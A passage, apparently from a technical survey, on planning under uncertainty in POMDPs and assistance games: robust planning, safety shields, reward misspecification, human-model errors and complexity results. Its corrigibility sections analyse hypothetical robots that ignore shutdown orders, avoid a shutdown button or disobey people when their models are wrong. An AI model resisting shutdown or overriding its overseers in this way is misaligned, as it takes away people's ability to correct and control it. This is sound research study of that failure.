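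$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal M} V_m^\pi(b_0)$$

Suppose the designer knows only that the chance of a trap is between 10% and 60%. Trying the new routine is worth between 80 and 180, and a robust agent stays because the worst case, 80, is less than the 100 it gets by staying. If the range were 10% to 40%, the worst case would be 120 and the agent would try the routine, accepting up to a 40% chance of ruin. Robust planning guards against wrong probabilities but is still risk-neutral within each model. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent follows the same rule, using its own beliefs to choose the set of models.

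The size of the set of models determines how cautious the agent is. A set that is too small may leave out the true model, and one that is too large can make every useful action look bad. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) cites Galesloot and colleagues' *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2025) as a recent example of research on planning with such sets.

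### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, start with lists of bad states and goal states, then look for the beliefs from which some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 and never enters a bad state. They call these beliefs the winning region, and the shield blocks any action that might take the agent out of it.

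For this purpose, it matters which states the agent considers possible, not how likely they are. The designer therefore needs to know which transitions can happen, but not their probabilities, so a learning agent can use the shield while it explores.

Ignoring probabilities also makes the shield extremely conservative. In the one-way choice, it would block the new routine even if the chance of a trap were one in a million. At a 1% chance, blocking it gives up 98 units of expected reward. In the tiger problem, no number of growls completely rules out either door, so an agent that must never meet the tiger could never open a door and would have to listen forever.

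The usual reply is to accept a small risk. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents a robot's belief about its position as many sampled positions. A safety filter changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible while keeping nearly all of those positions out of the unsafe area. A separate controller reduces the robot's uncertainty about its position.

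The experiments covered two tasks, with 100 simulations of each. In one, a robot moving along a line had to stop near the center, but its sensor worked best right beside the unsafe area. In the other, the robot moved in two dimensions and could measure only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal and stayed safe throughout.

| Controller | Line: stayed safe | Line: succeeded | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: succeeded |
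|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| With the safety filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| With both | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Best constrained-POMDP solver | 79% | 56% | 99–100% | 0% |

In the antenna task, the filter alone kept the robot safe but usually left it stuck, because the robot's position was too uncertain for it to approach the goal. Gathering information made the filter much less restrictive. The comparison with the solvers is less clear, because the solvers limited average cost, which is a different problem.

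The guarantee also holds only if the filter can always find a safe enough movement, and it covers only one interval between measurements at a time. At 99% per interval, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to about 37% after 100 measurements, although the simulated robots did far better. In another task, where the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues lowered the level from 99% to 90% because at 99% the robot would not move at all.

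When no action meets the limit, a planner needs a fallback. Ho and colleagues' algorithm chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. An agent with a mentor could instead stop and ask, if stopping is safe.

These replies can fail when the designer overlooks a danger. A shield will let a robot pull down a shelf if a broken shelf isn't on its list of bad states. CVaR doesn't require dividing states into safe and unsafe, but it still needs a loss function that reflects the danger. Pessimistic agents that avoid unprecedented events don't need a list, but they also avoid harmless new events.

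### Could a better reward do the same?

One objection to all of these methods is that a risk-neutral agent that takes too many risks may have the wrong reward function. Expected utility theory supports this view. If someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign values to the outcomes so that the person always chooses the gamble with the highest average value. On this view, the reward function should account for an aversion to ruin by giving ruin a low enough value.

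In the one-way choice, a penalty that made a trap worth −9,800 instead of 0 would lead a risk-neutral agent to try the new routine only when the chance of a trap was below 1%, the same limit as under the cap. But the agent's limit would change with the payoffs. If a good routine were worth 300 instead of 200, the agent would accept a chance of up to about 2%, while the cap would stay at 1%.

When the risk is below the limit, the cap permits more reckless choices than the penalty does. Suppose another routine is worth 102 if it works and has a 0.9% chance of being a trap. The capped agent takes it, for an average gain of about 1 over staying. With the penalty included, the routine is worth only about 13, compared with 100 for staying. A fixed penalty also avoids the rover's inconsistency, because an ordinary POMDP agent that replans has no reason to abandon its original plan.

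The experiments don't refute the objection either. If −90 correctly describes the harm in the danger zones, then nine gains of 10 make up for it, and an agent loses nothing on average by entering. If it doesn't, the designer should have used a larger penalty. In the pushing task, hitting the obstacle carried a penalty of 50 with probability 0.1. If that applied to each collision, the risk-averse planners avoided only 5 or 6 points of penalty per episode, while reaching the goal 31 to 41 percentage points less often. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, that trade increases expected reward only if the goal is worth less than about 13 to 18 points.

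But the objection assumes that designers can find the right numbers. To get the one-way choice right, they need to know whether ruin is worth −980 or −9,800, because the acceptable risk is about 8% with the first value and 1% with the second. A limit on the probability of ruin may be easier to state, justify and check, even if it describes what people want more crudely. Some aims also depend on the whole run, such as never losing more than 50 in total. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express this unless the state includes the losses so far. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly adds the remaining safety budget to the state, and blocks actions that would leave too little of it.

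Other rules concern what the agent knows. Christoffersen and colleagues consider a robot that should make sure people have what they need before they leave home. If it can predict from other clues that someone needs an umbrella, an ordinary reward may never require it to ask. A reward that depends on the robot's beliefs could require it to ask, but designers would again have to decide how much asking is worth.

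Christoffersen and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in a simulated scavenger hunt. The agent had to find a hint before choosing one of three markers, and choosing too early counted as a failure. They wrote the rule into a belief-space planner and trained a neural network to imitate its plans. The network succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 5% for agents trained on a reward that penalized hitting walls and choosing wrongly. One of the reward-trained agents found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. This suggests that the reward was hard to learn from, so the experiment is evidence that rules can be easier to teach. It doesn't show that no reward could express them. The experiment used a single training run per method, and the planner needed a model of the problem simple enough to plan with.

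## What happens when the agent's model is wrong?

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. If the agent has ruled out the truth, the probabilities of its other hypotheses still add up to 100%, so it can become almost certain of a false one.

The file assistant, for example, expects a user to delete any similar file 80% of the time if they want the folder deleted and 10% of the time if they want it archived. Suppose this user wants to delete the duplicates and keep the originals, a possibility the assistant hasn't considered, and deletes 10 of 20 similar files. Both hypotheses predict this badly, but "archive" does worse. Starting from even odds, the assistant becomes 99.7% sure that the user wants everything deleted. It stops asking at 99.1%, so it deletes the folder. If it had given the third possibility a prior probability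 of just 1%, that probability would have risen to 64% after 20 files, and to over 99% after 40 files at the same rate.

Misspecification, a gap between the agent's model and reality, can affect the prior over objectives, the human model or the dynamics.

### Errors in the objective

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove an agent's reason to defer. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, the reward parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe plan is worth 1 and a risky plan is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the risky plan's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The robot's model doesn't include the possibility of such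 an error.

The faulty robot prefers the risky plan for both values of $\theta$, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice. It treats an order to shut down as more evidence about $\theta$, so it ignores the order too. The fault coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, people would do better never to switch the robot on. The off-switch game gave the opposite result because it assumed that the robot's belief about the value of its action was correct.

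Carey then tries several repairs. One is to hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, so that the human can order the safe plan first and a shutdown second. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where shutdown is possible if it can. Another repair is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even a working robot shut down. A third is to give the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts. Hudson's method, described earlier, needs a similar assumption.

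Nayebi studies the class of POMDPs in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, and proves that no single reward function makes an agent that maximizes its expected total reward meet all five conditions for corrigibility throughout that class. Nayebi's design therefore uses five separate rewards. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent does follow shutdown orders, including that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

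### Missing features and disobedience

A designer is more likely to leave something out of an objective than to reverse its sign. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such omissions in a setting where a human gives orders and a robot may disobey them. The robot describes each action by a list of features and infers from the orders how much the human cares about each feature.

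As in the off-switch game, some disobedience is good if the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes makes mistakes. The best robot obeys every order only when the human is perfectly rational.

A sensible order can look like a mistake to an agent whose model lacks a feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot compares three routes by length and toll only. One is short and cheap, one is long and expensive, and one is exactly halfway between them on both. No combination of weights on length and toll makes the middle route the single best choice, so the robot won't take it when told to, even though the person may want it because it is well lit.

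In simulations with ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to at first, but eventually gained the full benefit of acting on their own judgment. So it is safer to include too many features than too few. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a robot with an incomplete list of features keeps choosing worse actions some of the time, however long it observes the human.

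### Errors in the human model

An assistant can consider the right objectives and still misread what people do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

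The usual human model gives each option $c$ in a set $C$ the probability

$$\Pr(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the shopper's preferred pack, whichever it is, is worth 2 more than the other. Each purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the robot is 88% sure after one purchase and 99.8% sure after three. If the shopper never saw the other pack, the purchases show nothing about which one they prefer.

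Freedman and colleagues used simulated gridworlds containing lava to test several kinds of error in a robot's assumptions about a human's options. When the human's real set of options and the robot's assumed set both included the best option, and one set contained the other, the errors canceled out on average. The worst results came when the human couldn't choose the best option and the robot's set left out some of the human's real options. For example, a human with two bad routes would pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot compared that route only with shorter, safer ones, it concluded that the human liked lava and long routes. The average loss in such cases was about 2.1, against 0.2 when the robot's set included everything the human could do.

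Misjudging how much people discount the future can also reverse what an agent infers from their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. Suppose stopping gives 91 now and −100 one step later, and going straight gives 0. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values stopping at $91 - 90 = 1$, so they stop. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.95 takes their choice as evidence that stopping is worthwhile, but at 0.95 the true value of stopping is $91 - 95 = -4$, which is worse than going straight.

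A smaller error can cause the same problem if the rewards are larger. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.901 and rewards of 9,001 and −10,000, the values are 1 and −9. Skalse and Abate prove that standard human models can't guarantee an accurate inference if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount. In their analysis, a wrong value of $\beta$ doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many kinds of error, while a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none.

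These are worst-case results. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct tiny biases that cause very large errors, but they argue that real biases are rarely so unlucky. They prove that

$$E\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one. The right side measures how far the person's real policy $\pi^*$ is from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, so a better human model lowers the limit on the error. The result requires the probability of each action to depend on $\theta$ in a smooth, single-peaked way (strong log-concavity), with $c$ measuring how sharp the peak is. In gridworlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the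 inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often this condition holds, and that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. But their own guarantee fails if even one possible reward function causes problems. In the example above, if no reward were larger than 100, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would change the value of stopping by at most 0.1. The disagreement is mainly about which reward functions and biases an assistant will encounter.

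*Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that ordinary biases matter. In its simulations, a person's bias did much more harm when the robot assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew about the bias. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may head for a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

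### Errors in the dynamics

The agent also needs to know what actions do, to plan its own and to interpret other people's. Suppose someone takes a shortcut that is worth 10 to them, despite a 1% chance of a fine. The fine is then no worse than −1,000 to them. A robot that estimates the chance at 2% will conclude that the fine is no worse than −500. Skalse and Abate prove that errors in the transition probabilities, like errors in the discount factor, can rule out any guarantee even when they are arbitrarily small.

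Sometimes the person, rather than the agent, is wrong about the dynamics. Hong and colleagues mention people operating a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. If the robot assumes that they know what each control does, it may interpret their mistakes as attempts to reach a different goal.

### The inference ceiling

An assistant may fail to correct a false belief about a human's goal even when the true goal is among those it considers and the human makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in a task where a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the human places the third, and the robot places the fourth. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

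The robot reads the human literally, meaning that it assumes the human builds as if alone and picks at random between equally good moves. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they place one at the side half the time. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the wide shape. If the robot's starting belief in the wide shape is $b$, its new belief is

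$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

| Starting belief in the wide shape | After a block at the side | Shape the robot completes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Tall |
| 20% | 33% | Tall |
| 33.3% | 50% | Either |
| 50% | 67% | Wide |
| 80% | 89% | Wide |

Suppose the human wants the wide shape but the robot initially assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to the tall one. If the human places a block at the side, the robot still favors the tall shape and adds a block on top. If the human places a block on top, the robot adds one at the side. Both moves lead to the tall shape, so the human cannot prevent it.

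Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If the human has $k$ equally good moves for the true goal and $m$ for the wrong one, a move that suits both multiplies the odds of the true goal by at most $m/k$ when the robot assumes the human is perfectly rational. In a longer task, the human's later moves might still correct the robot if they come before it does something irreversible.

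### Reading actions as signals

The ceiling disappears if the robot expects the human to choose moves partly to influence it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a robot that takes the human's moves literally and sometimes makes mistakes, then add a human who anticipates that robot's responses, and finally a robot that interprets moves as coming from that human.

Suppose the literal robot starts with 20% belief in the wide shape. At one of the paper's noise settings, the human who anticipates its responses would expect these rewards, counting +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one:

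| What the human wants | Place a block at the side | Place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to start on top, because the literal robot is then less likely to make a mistake, so only someone who wants the wide shape would start at the side. A robot that expects a perfectly rational human to reason this way becomes certain after one block at the side that the human wants the wide shape, unless it initially gave that shape zero probability.

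Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal leads the human to a different set of best signals, and the pair does as well as it would if the robot already knew the goal. The paperclip example isn't action-separable, because the human gave up 0.02 to send a clearer signal, and neither is any game with more goals than human actions. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, and the only test is the block task.

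### What if people aren't signaling?

A robot that expects signals may find them where there are none. In the block task, suppose the robot's 20% starting belief in the wide shape is accurate. The chance of building the right shape is then:

| | Human signals | Human builds as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects signals | 100% | 60% |
| Robot reads literally | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The other robot misreads everyone who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people signal.

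Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this pattern is general. In any game where the human and robot share a payoff, a literal robot, which assumes the human isn't teaching, does at least as well with a human who teaches as a robot that expects teaching does with a human who doesn't. The proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that teaching the literal robot doesn't lower the payoff.

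Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people in a gridworld where three colors of tile could each be safe or dangerous. Even with the participants who knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, the robot that expected teaching identified the safe colors slightly less often than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model described only 70% of these participants better than the literal model did, and this mixture explained only part of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan also show that a human model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring goals, because it may be more accurate about details that don't distinguish one goal from another.

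Hadfield-Menell's dissertation finds a similar weakness when a human uses actions purely as a code to tell a robot what they have learned. The pair can learn as well as possible this way, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently than the human intended.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control, whether or not its human model is accurate. In the block task, someone who gets the wrong shape from this robot could learn to start with a different block. With a literal robot that strongly expects the tall shape, someone who wants the wide one has no better move to learn, because neither move works. This is a good reason to prefer signal reading for repeated use, where people can learn how the robot interprets their actions, but a weaker reason for a single task with a stranger.

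### Broader models

The obvious remedy is to give the agent more hypotheses. Milli and colleagues recommend adding features, and Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had more options rather than fewer. Some researchers also use richer models of people. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that tracks a person's cognitive limits as they work, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning, whereas earlier methods assumed that the person's policy was fixed.

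A broader model helps only if it includes the truth or something close enough. A robust planner, which prepares for the worst model in a set, has the same limitation. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one at all. Carey adds that an agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

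Considering a broad range of hypotheses can also make preferences impossible to identify. If someone always chooses tea, they may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and always choose badly. An agent that considers both explanations equally likely can't tell them apart by watching more choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem when the agent learns both the reward and a model of how the person chooses from the same behavior. The designer has to assume something about how people choose, and Skalse and Abate think no such assumption will be completely accurate.

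### Checking the model and falling back

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so an agent needs a separate check to detect when all of them fit the evidence badly. The assistant that saw 10 deletions in 20 files should have doubted its hypotheses, because the chance of seeing 10 or fewer deletions would have been about 0.3% if the user had wanted everything deleted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should switch to a safe default policy when a person does something that is impossible under its model.

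Milli and colleagues tested a similar check for missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, from each order alone, which preferences would best explain it. If the robot's list of features is complete, those preferences should nearly always lead it to choose the action the human ordered. If they often lead to a different action, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

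This kind of check can find only errors that worsen the agent's predictions. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. The robot with the wrong discount factor can also explain the person's choice perfectly while misjudging its value.

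The agent's fallback also has to be safe. Doing nothing is harmless when the agent is tidying a folder, but not when it is driving in traffic. If the fallback is to obey the human, how well it works depends on how good the human's orders are.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. That is much less to get right than a complete model of what people want. But even when the agent's objective is wrong, the rest of the agent must have some incentive to preserve the module and no incentive to remove or avoid it.

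## How hard is it to compute the best plan?

Even an agent with a perfectly accurate model may be unable to work out its best plan. With 3 actions and 2 observations, a plan for 5 steps is a policy tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 nodes. Each node can take any of the 3 actions, so there are $3^{31}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$, possible plans. A sixth step raises the number to $3^{63}$, or about $10^{30}$.

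### Too many histories, too many beliefs

A planner can work backwards, finding the best action after each possible history, instead of comparing whole trees. Each step multiplies the number of histories by only 6, giving 7,776 after 5 steps but about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ after 20. Researchers call this growth the curse of history. An MDP avoids it because the planner can treat all histories that reach the same state alike, so it needs only one best action per state and step. Dobson and colleagues estimate that planning in an MDP takes about $K^4$ operations if the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most $K$.

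The planner could instead use beliefs, rounded to a grid. This works well when there are few possibilities, but the grid grows quickly with their number, which is the curse of dimensionality:

| Possible hidden facts | Beliefs, with probabilities rounded to 1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion |

An assistant that can observe everything except the user's goal needs a grid only over beliefs about that goal. The file assistant considers two possible goals, so it can describe its belief with a single number. But if a user has 20 separate yes-or-no preferences, the number of possible goals exceeds a million and a grid becomes infeasible.

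### A logic puzzle in disguise

A cleverer method might avoid these counts, so they don't prove that planning is hard. The proofs translate a problem already thought to be hard into a planning problem. A common choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "$x_1$ is true, $x_4$ is false or $x_7$ is true".

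Suppose one of $m$ clauses is drawn at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets the variables one at a time, observes nothing, and earns 1 if its settings satisfy the hidden clause. If some assignment satisfies all the clauses, the best plan has an expected reward of 1. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least one clause, so the best plan's expected reward is at most $1 - 1/m$. Computing this expected reward therefore determines whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses.

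With 100 clauses, the planner has to distinguish a best value of 1 from a best value of 0.99 or less. If the agent instead plays 500 rounds, each with a new secret clause, and earns the reward only if it wins them all, the best value is either 1 or less than 0.01, so a rough estimate is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient planner for this blind agent would prove that P = NP, which few researchers believe.

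Observations make planning harder because the plan must also cover every observation that might arrive. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An efficient planner could be used to solve all of those problems efficiently, including every problem in NP. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that the 1987 proof covers only planners that must be extremely precise. Later authors proved that planning is PSPACE-hard even if the planner may miss the best value by a constant amount.

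The best plan can be hard to store as well as to compute. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, under a standard assumption about complexity classes, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length. Policies that react only to the latest observation are short, but finding the best one is still NP-hard.

### Assistants, teams and endless runs

An assistant's planning problem can be hard even when the assistant sees the world perfectly. Fern and colleagues proved that planning in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a completely predictable result. The difficulty comes from the number of goals and the many ways the person's behavior can reveal them.

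Planning for two agents with separate observations is harder still. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that it is NEXP-hard. NEXP includes problems that provably take exponential time, so no efficient algorithm exists for this kind of planning, whether or not P = NP. Assistance games in which both players see the whole world avoid this result because they can be reduced to a coordination POMDP.

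Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that, for endless runs, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. A long enough finite plan can still come as close to the best value as desired. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 in total. But a planner can't always make an exact comparison with a target, because if the best value equals the target, better approximations never rule out that it lies slightly above or below.

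### When every observation is informative

The blind agent's puzzle is hard because the agent sees nothing. Golowich and colleagues studied POMDPs in which every observation carries some information about the state. Let $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ be the probabilities of the possible observations when the state has distribution $b$. The POMDP is $\kappa$-observable if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

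where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In other words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa = 1/2$. A growl that comes from the correct side 85% of the time has $\kappa = 0.7$.

The condition doesn't restrict how the world changes. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because designers can often add better sensors even when they can't alter the system. But the observations must be informative at every step, whatever the agent does. The tiger problem doesn't meet the condition, because an agent that opens a door learns nothing about where the tiger will be next. An assistant that learns about the user's goal only when it asks doesn't meet it either.

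Informative observations make planning easier because they make the distant past unimportant. One agent listening for the tiger might start out 99% sure that it is on the left, while another starts at 50%. After both hear four more growls from the left than from the right, their beliefs are 99.999% and 99.9%. Golowich and colleagues compare an agent that remembers everything with one that starts from a uniform belief and uses only the last $t$ steps. A single observation can widen the gap between the two agents' beliefs, but on average the gap shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows.

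A planner can therefore consider only short recent histories, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. If $S$, $A$ and $O$ are now the numbers of states, actions and observations, and $H$ is the number of steps, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is quasipolynomial, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. For a problem of size $K = 1{,}000$, for example, $K^4$ is $10^{12}$, $K^{\log_2 K}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^K$ is about $10^{301}$.

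Planning can be hard even when every pair of states looks different. Golowich and colleagues modify the clause puzzle so that each clause has two versions, and each version produces a different half of the possible observations. This makes any two states look clearly different. But an agent that considers the two versions of each clause equally likely expects the same observations from every clause, so it is effectively blind again.

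### Guessing the state

Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that also allows quasipolynomial planning. Imagine a decoder that sees only the latest observation $y$ and guesses the state, choosing $s$ with probability $D(s \mid y)$. The POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state:

$$\sum_y \Pr(y \mid s)\, D(s \mid y) \;\ge\; \rho \quad \text{for every } s$$

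The four-cell corridor, with one recognizable goal and three identical plain cells, isn't observable for any positive $\kappa$, because the plain cells all produce the same observation. But it is 1/3-decodable, because a decoder that guesses among the plain cells at random is right a third of the time. More generally, if each observation could come from at most $m$ states, the problem is at least $1/m$-decodable. Every observable POMDP is also decodable, with $\rho$ at least a constant times $\kappa^2$.

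Designers can check the new condition because linear programming finds the best decoder in polynomial time. Computing the best $\kappa$, however, is NP-hard.

The proof relies on the guesses that happen to be right. In the corridor, the chance that 12 guesses in a row are all wrong is less than 1%. If the agent knew when the decoder had last been right, it could start from that state and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, so it keeps its last $L$ actions and observations, along with a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. Those probabilities carry whatever still matters from the more distant past, so the agent's belief doesn't have to forget its starting point quickly. After rounding the probabilities, a planner has a finite list of situations to consider, and its running time is at most a polynomial times

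$$\Big(\frac{C_1\, AOSH}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

for some constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$.

Both theorems assume that rewards depend only on what the agent observes, so they don't directly cover an assistant that never observes its rewards. Such an assistant can still plan with a grid of beliefs if there are only a few possible goals.

### A lower bound loses its support

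Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better than quasipolynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The proof reuses the clause puzzle, but adds a sensor that shows the whole state with probability $\kappa$ and a random state otherwise. An agent that sees the secret clause can easily satisfy it. The construction therefore has the agent set $\sqrt{\kappa n}$ variables at a time, which keeps each round short, and repeats the round so often that the sensor almost certainly shows only random states throughout some rounds. With 200 variables and $\kappa = 1/2$, a round takes 20 steps, the sensor shows only random states in about one round in a million, and there are about $8 \times 10^{15}$ rounds. As before, the agent earns the reward only if it wins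 every round. If no assignment satisfies all the clauses, the best value is at most one half.

Ignoring smaller factors, this POMDP has size $K \approx e^{2\sqrt{\kappa n}}$, so $n \approx (\ln K)^2/4\kappa$. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly than $\log K / \kappa$ would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time and contradict ETH. Dobson and colleagues note that the same bound applies to decodable POMDPs.

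In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

up to polynomial factors. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to disprove the hypothesis. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH, Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers soon found simpler arguments. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

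The 2022 lower bound is therefore unsupported. It could still be true, and the new algorithm doesn't produce a faster planner, because the proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems, not planning problems into logic puzzles. The PSPACE, NEXP and undecidability results don't depend on ETH.

A weaker assumption restores most of the bound. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict SH.

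Suppose a planner for observable POMDPs with a fixed $\kappa$ ran in time $K^{(\log K)^{1-\delta}}$. Applying it to the 2022 construction would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n^{1-\delta/2})}$, which SH rules out. Neither paper states this result, but it follows from combining them. If SH is true, quasipolynomial time is still close to the best possible.

To rule out only polynomial-time planners, it is enough to assume that 3-SAT can't be solved in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$. Assuming P ≠ NP is not enough for this proof, because the POMDP has size exponential in $\sqrt{n}$. For the version in which only pairs of states look different, the POMDP has polynomial size, so P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a polynomial-time planner accurate to within $1/m$.

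The refutation doesn't make real puzzles any faster to solve, at least with OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

### What hardness means in practice

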